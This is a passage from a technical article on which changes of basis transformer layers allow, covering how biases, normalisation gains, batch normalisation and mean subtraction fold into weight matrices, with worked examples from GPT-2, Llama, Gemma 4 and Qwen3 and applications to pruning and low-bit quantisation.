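b_O + Σ W_O b_V, summed over the heads.

This relies on the attention weights summing to one. In a variant where their sum depends on the input, the value bias would contribute a varying amount and could not be folded into a constant.

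We can move a value bias to the output, but we can't simply delete it. Morrow discusses value biases under the heading of irrelevant bias terms, because only the combined output bias affects the function, so a model with an output bias doesn't need separate value biases. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) says that the value bias plays a very important role, but it describes changing the bias without compensating elsewhere. Namazifar and colleagues replaced the value biases of a trained RoBERTa-large model with random numbers between −5 and 5, and its accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences fell from 96% to 49%.

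### Key biases cancel, unless the keys rotate

We usually can delete a key bias. The score of a query q with token j is

q · (W_K xⱼ + b_K) = q · W_K xⱼ + q · b_K,

and the last term is the same for every j. Adding a constant δ to all the scores multiplies every exponential in the softmax by e^δ, which then cancels when we divide by the total. Scores of 1 and 2 give weights of about 0.27 and 0.73, and so do scores of 6 and 7.

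*Multi-Head Attention* (2020) had already noted that one can always disable the key bias for this reason. Namazifar and colleagues derived the result independently and checked it on trained models. They set all the key biases in two sizes each of RoBERTa and BART to 0, 1, 10 or random numbers between −5 and 5, then fed the models 100 sentences from Wikipedia's article on machine learning. The final hidden values never changed by more than 0.0001. When they instead put random numbers into the query biases of the smaller RoBERTa, the largest change was between 10 and 100.

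The small remaining differences come from rounding. In exact arithmetic the softmax of (0.1, 0.2) equals that of (5.1, 5.2), but they found the computed values equal only to about nine decimal places, and such errors accumulate over many layers. On the sentiment task, accuracy with random key biases still matched the original to four decimal places.

They also trained GPT-2 small and RoBERTa-base from scratch with and without key biases, three times each, and found no significant difference in test loss. For GPT-2, the average loss was 2.9251 with the biases and 2.9250 without. This is expected from the algebra, since the loss doesn't depend on the key bias and the bias therefore receives zero gradient.

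A query bias doesn't cancel. It adds b_Q · W_K xⱼ to the score, which differs from token to token, so some tokens receive more attention whatever the query is. Folding a LayerNorm bias β into the attention layer that follows adds W_Qβ to the query bias, W_Kβ to the key bias and W_Vβ to the value bias. The key term cancels in the softmax and the value term moves on to the output bias, so β amounts to a query bias and an output bias.

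Key biases no longer cancel under rotary position encoding, which many language models use to represent the order of tokens. This encoding groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The rotation normally comes after the bias is added, so it rotates the bias too. The bias then contributes q · Rb_K to the score, where R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so this term varies with j.

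*Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) derives the leftover term for a model that attends to two objects at different positions. The difference between the objects' attention scores contains the key bias multiplied by the difference between the rotations at the two positions, which is generally not zero.

Suppose the query and the key bias are both (1, 0) and the pair turns by 60 degrees per position. The bias then adds 1 to the token's score with itself, 0.5 to its score with the token before and −0.5 to its score with the one before that. A key bias can therefore make a head attend more to tokens at certain distances, regardless of what the tokens are. The blog post *The Amazing Effect of the Bias Term* proposes using biases this way to keep attention local without adding an extra term to the attention scores.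 It considers local attention essential for handling texts longer than those seen in training. The experiments by Namazifar and colleagues don't test this, because they used RoBERTa, BART and GPT-2, which do not have rotary encoding.

Even when the key bias has an effect, it doesn't single out axes. The rotations do restrict the allowed changes of basis. Morrow sketches an argument that any allowed change S must commute with every rotation, which leaves one rotation and one scale factor for each pair of coordinates. A head with 128 coordinates then has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. But any of these changes can be applied to the key bias along with the key matrix, so the bias adds no further restriction.

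### Batch normalisation after training

Batch normalisation, common in image networks, standardises each channel with statistics taken over many examples, where LayerNorm uses the coordinates of a single vector. For channel i it computes

yᵢ = γᵢ(uᵢ − μᵢ)/√(vᵢ + ε) + βᵢ,

where γᵢ and βᵢ are a learned gain and bias, μᵢ and vᵢ are the mean and variance of the channel, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

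During training, batch normalization computes the mean and variance from the current batch. The output for one example therefore depends on the others in the batch, so no fixed matrix can replace the operation. It also singles out the channel basis, because it gives every channel the same variance. Rotating the channels before normalizing would give a different result from rotating them afterward.

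At inference, when the finished network is in use, batch normalisation uses averages of these statistics that it stored during training. Everything in the formula except uᵢ is now a constant. Write sᵢ for γᵢ/√(vᵢ + ε), and suppose that a convolution with weights W and bias b produced u. Then

s ⊙ (Wx + b − μ) + β = (diag(s) W)x + s ⊙ (b − μ) + β.

A convolution applies the same weights at every position of an image, and the weights that produce one channel form a filter. Folding multiplies the i-th filter by sᵢ and replaces its bias. Suppose a filter without a bias outputs 10, the stored mean is 4, the variance is 9, the gain is 6 and β is 1. Ignoring ε, s = 6/√9 = 2, so batch normalisation gives 2 × (10 − 4) + 1 = 13. The folded filter outputs 20, and adding its new bias, 2 × (0 − 4) + 1 = −7, also gives 13.

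Batch normalisation can safely be folded into the preceding convolution. A following convolution often pads the image with zeros after the normalisation has added its constants. Folding those constants into a single new bias in that convolution would include them at the padded positions too, making the outputs near the edge wrong. The scale factors alone could be folded forward without this problem.

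The first step of the criterion requires an operation to be affine when its parameters are fixed. Batch normalisation meets this requirement after training because its stored statistics count as parameters. LayerNorm does not, since it computes a new mean and standard deviation for every vector even after training.

### Multipliers on rows and columns

Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Multipliers*, attach learned scales directly to the weight matrices of a language model. They work on the Falcon models, and they replace each entry Wᵢⱼ with rᵢWᵢⱼcⱼ. In matrix form this is

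diag(r) W diag(c).

The row multipliers r rescale the layer's output, as LayerScale does, and the column multipliers c rescale its input, as a normalisation gain does. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, they add 8,192 numbers to the matrix's own 16.8 million or so.

For inference, Velikanov and colleagues multiply the three factors together once and keep only the product, so the finished model needs no extra memory or time. If W has rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), with r = (2, 1) and c = (1, 0.5), the merged matrix has rows (2, 2) and (3, −0.5). A model without multipliers could have exactly this matrix, so the multipliers don't let the network compute anything new. Any benefit must come from their effect on training.

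Velikanov and colleagues note that the gain of an RMSNorm already acts as a set of column multipliers for the next layer, so giving that layer its own column multipliers as well is redundant. In a gated MLP, the gate and up projections share one gain. Replacing it with separate column multipliers for each projection would allow the two sets to differ, an option they mention but did not test. In either case, merging the gain or the multipliers into the projections leaves two ordinary matrices.

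They also point out a redundancy further inside the gated MLP, which computes

W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x).

Multiplying the k-th row of W_up by 3 triples the k-th entry of the product in brackets. Multiplying the k-th column of W_down by 3 has the same effect on the output, so row multipliers on W_up and column multipliers on W_down duplicate each other. A row multiplier on W_gate has no such duplicate, because it acts before the SiLU, and no rescaling passes through a SiLU. This fits the placement they give for avoiding redundancy, which has row multipliers on W_gate, none on W_up, and both row and column multipliers on W_down.

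In attention without rotary encoding, row multipliers on the query matrix and on the key matrix are duplicates, since only the product of the two affects the score. With rotary encoding, a multiplier can move from the queries to the keys only if both coordinates of a rotated pair have the same multiplier, because an uneven rescaling of the pair doesn't commute with the rotation. Each multiplier still merges into its own matrix, since the rotation comes after the matrix and its multiplier.

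## Normalisation: nonlinear, but nearly neutral among axes

Once we have folded its gain into the next matrices, an RMSNorm layer only divides:

N(x) = x/RMS(x) = √d · x/‖x‖

Here d is the number of coordinates and ‖x‖ is the length of x. No matrix can absorb the division, but the divisor depends on the coordinates only through the length, which an orthogonal matrix Q leaves unchanged. Therefore

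N(Qx) = √d · Qx/‖Qx‖ = Q(√d · x/‖x‖) = Q N(x)

and it makes no difference whether we rotate before the division or after it. In practice the layer also adds a small constant ε under the square root, so that it never divides by zero. Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, prove that the identity stays exact with ε included, provided that any gain is a single number for the whole vector.

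### What the division rules out

Without normalisation, every invertible matrix is an allowed change of basis for the residual stream. The division rules out many of these. Suppose we double the first coordinate before dividing. N maps (1, 0) and (2, 0) to the same vector, (1.41, 0), and the doubling leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so a compensating matrix B would have to be the identity. But N(1, 1) = (1, 1) and N(2, 1) = (1.26, 0.63), which are different vectors, so no B works.

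The general case is similar. If N(Ax) = B N(x) for every x, then Ax and Bx always point in the same direction, so B must be a fixed multiple of A. Comparing the lengths of the two sides shows that A stretches every vector by the same factor, so A must be an orthogonal matrix times a scalar. The scalar cancels exactly only when ε is zero, but the difference is tiny for a realistic ε.

After the division, lengths and angles in the stream have a fixed meaning up to an overall scale, but the axes still don't, because we can rotate any axis to point in any direction.

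### Rotating a whole transformer

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, extended this from a single layer to the whole network. They call the result computational invariance: one can rotate the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm without changing any of its outputs. For a pre-norm model, the procedure is:

1. Fold each normalisation gain g into every matrix that reads the normalised vector, so that W_in becomes W_in diag(g). The unembedding matrix absorbs the gain of the last normalisation.
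2. Choose an orthogonal matrix Q and multiply every embedding vector by it.
3. Rotate everything that writes to the stream. Each output matrix W_out becomes Q W_out, and its bias b_out becomes Q b_out.
4. Counter-rotate everything that reads from the stream. Each W_in diag(g) becomes W_in diag(g) Qᵀ, and so does the unembedding matrix. The biases of these layers stay as they were.

We can verify this by following one vector through a block. The stream starts as Qx instead of x, and the division gives Q N(x). Q then cancels as it did in the block without normalisation. The branch computes the same intermediate values as before and returns its original output multiplied by Q, so the stream enters the next block still rotated by Q. After the last block, the unembedding matrix cancels the remaining Q.

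For example, let x = (1, 7), whose root mean square is 5, so N(x) = (0.2, 1.4). With gain (5, 1) and the single-row reading matrix (1, 1), the layer outputs 1 + 1.4 = 2.4. Now let Q have rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Then Qx = (−5, 5), whose root mean square is also 5, so N(Qx) = (−1, 1). Folding the gain into the reading matrix gives the row (5, 1), and multiplying this row by Qᵀ gives (2.2, 4.6). Applying the new row to (−1, 1) gives 2.4, as before.

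Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) restate the theorem in *QuaRot*, adding the condition that the normalisation must not rescale coordinates. They meet this condition by absorbing the gains first. They wanted to store a language model's weights and activations in 4 bits per number. Rounding to 4 bits is a coordinatewise operation, so the choice of axes affects the rounding error even though it doesn't affect the exact computation. If one coordinate is 10 and the others are near zero, the rounding steps have to be coarse enough to reach 10, and the small values are lost. The researchers therefore rotated the stream with a randomised Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same magnitude. In two dimensions, such a matrix can turn (10, 0) into (7.07, 7.07). The rotation removed the outliers from the MLP's input in the tenth layer of Llama-2 7B. The 4-bit version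 of Llama-2 70B kept 99% of the original's accuracy on standard tasks.

Rotating the residual stream adds no computation at run time, because the rotation can be folded into the weights. But to spread out the neuron values inside an MLP, Ashkboos and colleagues had to insert a Hadamard multiplication just before the down-projection, and it runs on every input. The down-projection can absorb the reverse rotation, but the matrices before the nonlinearity can't absorb the rotation itself. The criterion predicts this difference between the residual stream and the neurons.

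Yukhimchuk and colleagues make the same division in their proposal for users who run a language model on someone else's server. They propose that the user should rotate the embeddings with a secret orthogonal matrix and upload correspondingly rotated weights. They allow any orthogonal matrix in the residual stream, but only reorder the neurons in GPT-2's MLP layers. They acknowledge that the server can still compute norms, distances between vectors and attention scores, because rotations preserve these.

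They also replaced each vector of gains with a single number and fine-tuned the models, which raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.4%. This change wasn't necessary for exact rotation in a model such as Llama, because folding the gains into the next matrices, as in step 1, preserves what the model computes and lets one rotate it freely.

### One rotation for all layers

The rotation Q has to be the same in every block, because the skip connection copies the stream from one block to the next and has no weights of its own to absorb a change of rotation. If block 1 used Q₁ and block 2 used Q₂, the skip connection would need an extra multiplication by Q₂Q₁ᵀ to convert Q₁x into Q₂x.

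Ashkboos and colleagues accepted this drawback because they wanted to shrink the model. They rotated each block's activations onto their principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and deleted the coordinates with the least variation. They had first planned to use one rotation everywhere, but found that the activations of different blocks were not aligned. Deleting coordinates, unlike rotating them, changes what the model computes. Removing 25% of the coordinates raised the perplexity of Llama-2 70B from 3.32 to 4.60.

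Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, point out that the directions with the least variation aren't always the safest to delete. In Llama 3.2 3B, they changed the activations by the same amount in different directions and found that some affected the output much more than others. Choosing directions by both variation and effect on the output brought the pruned model's predictions closer to the original's. At 30% pruning, the divergence between them fell from 1.58 to 0.94, where zero would mean identical predictions.

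This is consistent with the rotation symmetry, which means only that the architecture has no preferred directions. Once the weights are fixed, some directions can matter more than others, and these can lie anywhere relative to the axes.

### Mean subtraction singles out one direction

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it divides. Like a gain, this is a linear operation. Ashkboos and colleagues write it as multiplication by the matrix

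M = I − **11**ᵀ/d

where **1** is the vector of ones. For x = (1, 7), the term **11**ᵀ/d gives (4, 4), so Mx = (−3, 3). Geometrically, M is a projection. It deletes the part of x that lies along the all-ones direction and keeps everything perpendicular to it.

Unlike the division, M singles out a direction, the vector of ones, but it treats all d axes alike because they all make the same angle with that vector. The coordinates define this direction, so if we rotate the stream by an arbitrary Q, the layer still subtracts the mean of the new coordinates and therefore deletes a different direction. Any rotation that leaves the all-ones direction in place still commutes with the whole of LayerNorm, apart from its gain and bias. For 4,096 coordinates, all the rotations together have 8,386,560 continuous degrees of freedom, and those that leave one direction in place have 8,382,465. Even before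 any folding, mean subtraction removes only 4,095 of them.

We can recover these as well. M sits between the residual stream and the division, so it can't move forward past the division into the next matrix. It can move backward, because the stream is a sum. The vector that reaches any LayerNorm is the token's embedding e plus the outputs of all the earlier branches, and M distributes over this sum:

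M(e + Σ(W_out h + b_out)) = Me + Σ((M W_out)h + M b_out)

So we subtract the mean from each embedding vector, each column of each output matrix and each output bias, replacing e with Me, W_out with M W_out and b_out with M b_out. For example, a column (5, 1) becomes (2, −2).

After this change, the coordinates of the stream always add up to zero. Subtracting their mean does nothing, and their standard deviation equals their root mean square, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result. We can then replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm and rotate the model by any Q.

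The fold changes the residual stream by deleting its component along the all-ones direction, which the original model computed but every LayerNorm then discarded. The folded model still has one special direction, the one that no matrix writes to. But this is now a property of the weights, so the direction rotates with them when we rotate the model.

### When LayerNorm can become RMSNorm

Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, work out when this replacement is possible in networks of any shape. They credit Jiang and colleagues with having shown it for pre-norm transformers in 2023. Their method traces the input of a LayerNorm backward through the network:

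- A linear layer ends the search successfully, because we can subtract the mean from its columns. Convolutions and recurrent layers count as linear here.
- An operation whose output always has mean zero also ends it successfully.
- Multiplication by a single number passes the search on to whatever came before.
- An addition, such as a residual connection, passes it on to every branch, and all of them must succeed.
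- Anything else, such as a ReLU or a softmax, makes the replacement fail.

Subtracting the mean in advance also fails when two vectors are joined end to end. For example, the vector formed by joining (1, 3) and (5, 7) has mean 4, so LayerNorm's subtraction gives (−3, −1, 1, 3). Subtracting each part's own mean before joining them gives (−1, 1, −1, 1) instead.

Subtracting the mean upstream changes the input to any other layer that uses the same vector without a LayerNorm in between. Guo and colleagues therefore also require that the change reach only LayerNorms, and they say common transformers meet this condition.

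They first found that none of GPT-2's 25 LayerNorms qualified, because the embeddings feed the residual stream and their method doesn't count an embedding as a linear layer. Adding one explicit mean subtraction after the embedding made all 25 qualify. One can avoid this extra operation by subtracting the means from the stored embedding tables beforehand, as Ashkboos and colleagues do. GPT-2 also uses its token table as the unembedding matrix, so the centred table would have to be a separate copy. In VMamba, a non-transformer image model, only 36 of 51 LayerNorms qualified, even with extra mean subtractions.

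For BERT, Guo and colleagues counted 24 of 25 without any extra operation, but they left out the learned gain at the end of LayerNorm for simplicity. The gain matters here because BERT is a post-norm model, in which the skip connection carries the output of one LayerNorm to the next. That output has mean zero without the gain, but generally not with it. For example, a gain of (2, 0.5) turns (−1, 1) into (−2, 0.5), whose mean is −0.75, and the skip connection has no matrix that could correct this. In a pre-norm model the problem doesn't arise, because the gain is applied only on the branch that leaves the stream, where it folds into the next matrices.

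The replacement speeds up inference by 2% to 12% without changing the model's predictions. It is not always exact during training, because many transformers use dropout, which sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero and so makes the vector's mean non-zero again.

### A commutation test, with and without folding

Diffusion transformers, which generate images, use normalisation layers that are hard to treat this way. In *KroQuant*, Bouquet, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) wanted to multiply the activations of such models by a learned invertible matrix, not necessarily a rotation, before rounding them to 4 bits. To see which normalisations commute with such a matrix, they tested rotations, the easiest case. They drew a random 64×64 orthogonal matrix R and a random batch X of 32 vectors with 64 coordinates each. For each type of normalisation, they computed Norm(XR)Rᵀ, which rotates, normalises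 and rotates back, and recorded the largest absolute difference from Norm(X).

GroupNorm, one of the types they tested, splits the coordinates into groups and normalises each group separately. AdaLN and AdaRMSNorm are versions of LayerNorm and RMSNorm whose gains the network computes from an input. The first two columns below give the test results, and the last gives what the criterion leaves after folding.

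| Normalisation | Largest difference | What remains after folding |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | division by the length; every rotation allowed |
| LayerNorm | 0.92 | the same as RMSNorm, if the matrices before and after it are free |
| BatchNorm | 1.3 | nothing at inference; a separate scale for each channel during training |
| GroupNorm | 2.1 | a separate division for each group; rotations inside a group allowed |
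| AdaLN | 4.2 | gains that change with the input |
| AdaRMSNorm | 4.4 | gains that change with the input |

Bouquet and colleagues conclude that only RMSNorm commutes with rotations. They attribute the other layers' failures to mean subtraction, to learned per-channel scales and shifts, or to both. They don't state which gains they used, but RMSNorm's difference of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ is rounding error, and gains that varied between coordinates would have made it larger. So the RMSNorm they tested had either no gain or the same gain everywhere, as a newly created layer does. AdaRMSNorm performs the same division, so its difference of 4.4 must come from gains or shifts that vary between coordinates.

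Uneven gains aren't needed to explain LayerNorm's 0.92 either. If the inputs were standard normal, the mean of 64 of them would typically be about 0.125 in size, and the largest of 32 such means would be around 0.28. Rotating back multiplies the subtracted mean by a different factor at each coordinate, and the largest of these factors is about 2.5. Mean subtraction alone would therefore give a difference of roughly 0.7, and smaller effects can account for the rest.

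The test therefore compares an RMSNorm without uneven gains to a LayerNorm that still subtracts the mean. An RMSNorm from a trained language model, with its learned gains, would also fail. Neither failure shows a lasting dependence on the axes, because separate folds remove the gains and the mean subtraction.

Folding the groups' mean subtraction into earlier matrices doesn't make GroupNorm commute with every rotation, because GroupNorm still divides each group by that group's own root mean square. A rotation that mixes coordinates from different groups changes those divisors, but a rotation within one group doesn't. GroupNorm therefore singles out how the coordinates are grouped, but not any axes within a group.

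The practical conclusion of *KroQuant* still holds despite this objection, because it concerns AdaLN, whose gain changes with the input. No fixed matrix can absorb such a gain, so Bouquet and colleagues had reason to apply their transformation at run time.

### Removing the division

Unlike the gain and the mean subtraction, the division can only be removed by changing the model. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) does this for all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing each LayerNorm's input-dependent standard deviation with a constant equal to its average. The resulting operation is affine, so it can be folded into neighbouring linear maps.

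Replacing every standard deviation at once damaged the models beyond repair. The researchers therefore replaced one at a time and fine-tuned the model after each replacement, for 300 to 800 steps in total. They also penalised differences in standard deviation between token positions, which trained the models to keep the removed divisor nearly constant.

The resulting models predict text almost as well as the originals. On a filtered version of the Pile, a large collection of text, the loss of GPT-2 Small rose from 2.79 to 2.88 and that of GPT-2 XL from 2.37 to 2.40. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, the altered XL model failed badly on a few sequences, which raised its average loss to 130, although its median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original. The division contributes little to performance on most text once the model has adapted to its absence,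 but it may still protect against rare, severe failures.

LayerNorm matters more for interpretability. Direct logit attribution estimates how much one component, such as an attention head, contributes directly to the model's output scores. It holds the last LayerNorm's divisor fixed, although removing the component would change it. In the original GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that the estimates for attention heads were off by 49% of the average size of the true effect. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero. Attribution patching, another common approximation, was not noticeably more accurate without LayerNorm, so LayerNorm can't be the main source of its errors.

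Removing the division also allows more changes of basis. In the altered models, every step from the residual stream into a branch is affine, so any invertible change of basis is allowed again, including ones that stretch some directions more than others. Such changes can alter the cosine similarity between two residual vectors, a common measure of how alike they are. In the original GPT-2, the allowed changes of basis preserve this similarity if each vector's mean is subtracted first.

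## Gains that have no linear map to fold into

A normalisation gain folds into the matrix after it, and LayerScale folds into the matrix before it. Some recent language models contain gains that cannot fold into a matrix on either side. Google's Gemma models normalise the output of each branch and multiply it by a gain before adding it to the residual stream. The Gemma 3 code in vLLM, a library for running language models, applies a normalisation called post_attention_layernorm to the attention output before the addition, and a similar one to the MLP output. Keras' *Gemma4Backbone model* lists four normalisations per block for Gemma 4, one before and one after each branch, with no option to switch them off. The mixture-of-experts code in MaxText, a library for training language models, also normalises the combined output of the routed experts and applies a gain before adding the output of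 the shared experts.

### Between a division and an addition

Write N for division by the root mean square and W for the last matrix of the branch. The block then computes

x_new = x + g ⊙ N(Wh)

Suppose Wh = (7, 1) and g = (2, 1). The root mean square of Wh is 5, so N(Wh) = (1.4, 0.2), and the gain turns this into (2.8, 0.2). To fold the gain backward, we would delete it and double the first row of W. The branch would then compute N(14, 1) = (1.41, 0.10), which has the right direction but about half the right length. No other choice of W works, because the length of g ⊙ N(Wh) varies with h. Every output of N has length √d, where d is the number of coordinates.

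Folding forward fails for the same reason as with LayerScale: the next layer reads the sum.

We can fold the signs of the gains backward into W, but not their sizes. Negating one row of W leaves the length of Wh unchanged, so we can turn a gain of −2 into 2 by negating the corresponding row.

### The ellipsoid of branch outputs

The vector n = N(Wh) lies on a sphere of radius √d, if we ignore the small constant ε in the division. The gain stretches this sphere by a different factor along each coordinate axis. The branch output y = g ⊙ n therefore satisfies

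(y₁/g₁)² + (y₂/g₂)² + … + (y_d/g_d)² = d

which describes an ellipsoid whose axes are the coordinate axes. Along the i-th axis it extends a distance of √d·|gᵢ| from the origin. With the gain (2, 1), it is an ellipse that reaches 2.83 along the first axis and 1.41 along the second.

If we rotate the residual stream by Q, the branch has to output Qy instead of y, and those vectors lie on the rotated ellipsoid. But the architecture stores the gain as d numbers, one per coordinate, so the branch's outputs lie on an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes, whatever values we give W and g. Q is therefore an allowed change of basis only if the rotated ellipsoid is also aligned with the axes. In two dimensions, rotating the ellipse by 90 degrees works because we can swap the two gains, but rotating it by 45 degrees doesn't because the ellipse is no longer aligned with the axes.

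To see which rotations work in general, write G for the diagonal matrix of the old gains and G′ for the new ones, and assume that no gain is zero and that Wh can point in any direction. The altered branch must produce a normalised vector n′ with G′n′ = QGn, so n′ = G′⁻¹QGn. Since n and n′ always have the same length, G′⁻¹QG must be orthogonal. Multiplying it by its transpose gives the identity, which rearranges to

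QG² = G′²Q, or entry by entry, qᵢⱼgⱼ² = g′ᵢ²qᵢⱼ

If row i of Q has non-zero entries in columns j and k, then gⱼ² and gₖ² both equal g′ᵢ², so the two gains have the same size. If all the gains differ in size, each row of Q has only one non-zero entry, so Q is a signed permutation, which reorders the axes and may reverse some of them.

A rotation can still mix coordinates whose gains are equally large. For example, the gains (2, 2, 1) give an ellipsoid with a circular cross-section in the first two coordinates, and we can rotate that plane freely. But the skip connection carries one rotation through the whole network, so two coordinates can mix only if their gains are equally large in every branch. This is very unlikely in a trained model with two such sets of gains per block.

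Unlike a ReLU, these gains fix the axes to a degree that depends on their values. If they are all equal, as they usually are at the start of training, the ellipsoid is a sphere and the gain matrix stays diagonal under any rotation. If they are nearly equal, it stays nearly diagonal. Rotating two coordinates by 45 degrees turns their gains a and b into a 2×2 matrix whose off-diagonal entries are (a − b)/2. For gains of 1.01 and 0.99, these entries are 0.01, and dropping them would change the branch output by about one percent. The architecture privileges the basis because it allows unequal gains, but we have to look at the weights to know how much this matters in a given model.

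### Storing a full matrix instead

An analyst can reply that nobody has to store a gain as a list of numbers. Replace it with a full matrix M = QG, leave W alone, and

Qx + M N(Wh) = Q(x + g ⊙ N(Wh))

holds exactly. The model has to store the full matrix and multiply by it for every token, since the division keeps M from merging with W.

This reply is correct, so a gain is a milder obstacle than an activation function. If we rotate the vector before a ReLU and insert a matrix that rotates it back, the ReLU still acts in its original axes. With the gain, no coordinatewise operation is left, because M is an ordinary matrix and further rotations can be folded into it.

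But replacing the gains with free matrices changes the architecture. In the original, the ellipsoids of all the branches share the same axes, whereas free matrices could give each ellipsoid its own orientation. The shared axes also remain in the rotated model's weights, because the columns of M are perpendicular and point along the axes of the rotated ellipsoid. If the gains differ in size, we can recover the original axes from these columns, up to order and sign. So the reply shows that we can analyse the model in any axes, but the original ones remain identifiable as directions.

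### Gemma 4 E2B, gain by gain

In *FlashNorm*, Graef, Makraduli and colleagues (2024) fold normalisation gains into the matrices that follow them, to simplify and speed up language models. Their organisation, OpenMachine, has published folded versions of several models, including *gemma-4-E2B-FlashNorm*, made from a small member of the Gemma 4 family. The developers folded the gains in 64-bit arithmetic and set the folded ones to 1, so the model still runs in standard software.

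| Gain | What it sits between | What OpenMachine did |
|---|---|---|
| Before attention | division, then query, key and value matrices | folded it into those matrices |
| After attention | division, then addition to the stream | left it |
| Before the MLP | division, then gate and up projections | folded it into both |
| After the MLP | division, then addition to the stream | left it |
| Final | division, then the unembedding matrix, shared with the embedding | left it |

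Some attention layers reuse another layer's keys and values. Such a layer applies only a query matrix to the normalised vector, so the gain before attention folds into that matrix alone. fairseq2, a library of model implementations, lists this sharing among Gemma 4's features.

In 64-bit arithmetic, the outputs of the folded and unfolded operations differed by about 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, folding changed the output scores of this architecture by at most 0.00056. Graef and colleagues point out that even an exact fold can change the generated text at lower precision. If two candidates for the next token are almost tied, rounding the merged weights can reverse their order, and the text diverges from there.

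Gemma 4 also makes one of its divisions unnecessary by normalising each head's queries, keys and values after computing them, which removes any overall factor. Dividing the stream vector x by its root mean square r before the projection W therefore has no effect: N(W(x/r)) = N(Wx), where N is the later normalisation. A request on Google's model page, *Eliminate pre-attention RMSNorm in Gemma 4 via scale invariance + weight folding*, says that the earlier normalisation's gain is still needed and must be folded into the projections before that normalisation is removed. Unlike division by r, an uneven gain changes the direction of the vector.

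The cancellation is exact only if ε is zero. When OpenMachine removed the division as well, the output scores changed by at most 0.00068, only slightly more than with folding alone, and perplexity changed by 0.0006%. Removing the division wouldn't work in Gemma 3, because its code in vLLM normalises queries and keys but not values.

Without the division, the residual stream enters attention only through matrices, which could absorb any invertible change of basis. The stream as a whole still allows no more changes of basis than before, because the MLP in the same block still divides by the stream's length and the branch-output gains still fix the axes.

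A gain's name doesn't show whether it can be folded. For *Qwen3 8B FlashNorm*, OpenMachine folded a gain called post_attention_layernorm. In Qwen3, the normalisation with that name comes after the attention output is added to the stream, and its output goes straight into the MLP's matrices. In Gemma, the normalisation with the same name comes before that addition, so its gain can't be folded this way. We have to trace the computation to tell which case applies.

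### Gains on queries and keys

Qwen3 has another kind of unfoldable gain inside its attention heads. Each head normalises its query and key vectors, multiplies them by gains, and then applies rotary position encoding, which turns the coordinates in pairs. The score of a query with a key is

n_qᵀ G_Q R G_K n_k

where n_q and n_k are the normalised vectors, G_Q and G_K the diagonal matrices of gains, and R the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. The normalisation blocks backward folding, as it does on Gemma's branch outputs. In the forward direction there is no learned matrix at all, only R and the other vector.

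If G_Q commuted with R, we could at least merge the two gains into one. For example, one pair of coordinates might have gains (2, 1) and a rotation by 90 degrees, which sends (1, 0) to (0, 1). Applying the gain to (1, 0) first gives (2, 0), which the rotation sends to (0, 2). Applying the rotation first gives (0, 1), which the gain leaves unchanged. For gains a and b and an angle θ, the matrices for the two orders differ by |(a − b) sin θ| in each off-diagonal entry. They are equal at every angle only if a = b, so a gain commutes with the encoding only if the two coordinates of each pair have the same gain.

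Even then, the gain remains in the computation. It can be moved past R and merged with G_K, which leaves one multiplier per coordinate pair between the two normalised vectors. The query and key gains also merge for coordinates that the encoding doesn't rotate, which exist in models with partial rotary encoding, such as Gemma 4. Graef and colleagues multiply the two gains for these coordinates and store only the product.

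The gains also remove freedom that rotary encoding leaves. By Morrow's argument, the encoding alone allows each pair of coordinates to be rotated by its own angle. If the query gains or the key gains within a pair differ in size, rotating the pair generally makes the gain matrix non-diagonal, as with the ellipse. Only rotations that swap or reverse the axes are then still allowed.

Graef and colleagues do have a way to remove the gains as a separate step when all the heads in a layer share them. The first coordinate of a rotated pair is

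g₁q₁ cos θ − g₂q₂ sin θ

so the model can store g₁ cos θ and g₂ sin θ in its tables of cosines and sines and skip the multiplication by g. This saves work at run time but does not free the axes, because the tables aren't a free linear map. At every position, they have to contain the rotation for that position combined with the same gains.

#### A matrix in place of the gain

In the May 2026 preprint *Influence-Inspired Spectral Rotations for Extreme Low-Bit LLM Quantization*, Pavlov needed to change these axes to store Qwen3-0.6B with 2 bits per weight. Pavlov rotated the rows of each head's query and key matrices onto the principal components of their outputs, so that most of the variation fell on a few rows. If the columns of U are those principal directions, the rotated matrix produces Uᵀy instead of y. The normalisation divides both by the same number, but the unchanged gain would multiply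 the wrong coordinates.

The solution was to replace the diagonal gain G with the full matrix GU. Since

GU(Uᵀy) = Gy

the head returns to its original axes before the rotary encoding, which receives exactly what it received in the unmodified model. At full precision, the output scores matched with a relative error of 6 × 10⁻⁶.

The more natural-looking matrix UᵀGU, which is the gain expressed in the new axes, leaves the queries and keys in those axes too, so the encoding rotates the wrong pairs of coordinates. If queries and keys used the same U, the score would still be right for two tokens at the same position, but generally not for other pairs. When Pavlov tried UᵀGU, the 2-bit model's perplexity was about 18,886. With GU it was 88.99, against 136.76 for the same quantiser without the rotation. These figures come from single runs, but the difference in perplexity between UᵀGU and GU is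 far too large to be noise.

Pavlov's matrix lets the analyst choose the axes used between the projection and the normalisation, but the rotary encoding still uses the original axes. Models without query and key normalisation, such as Qwen2.5, have no gain to replace, so Pavlov could use only rotations that commute with the encoding, which rotate each pair of coordinates separately.

### Scaling the skip path

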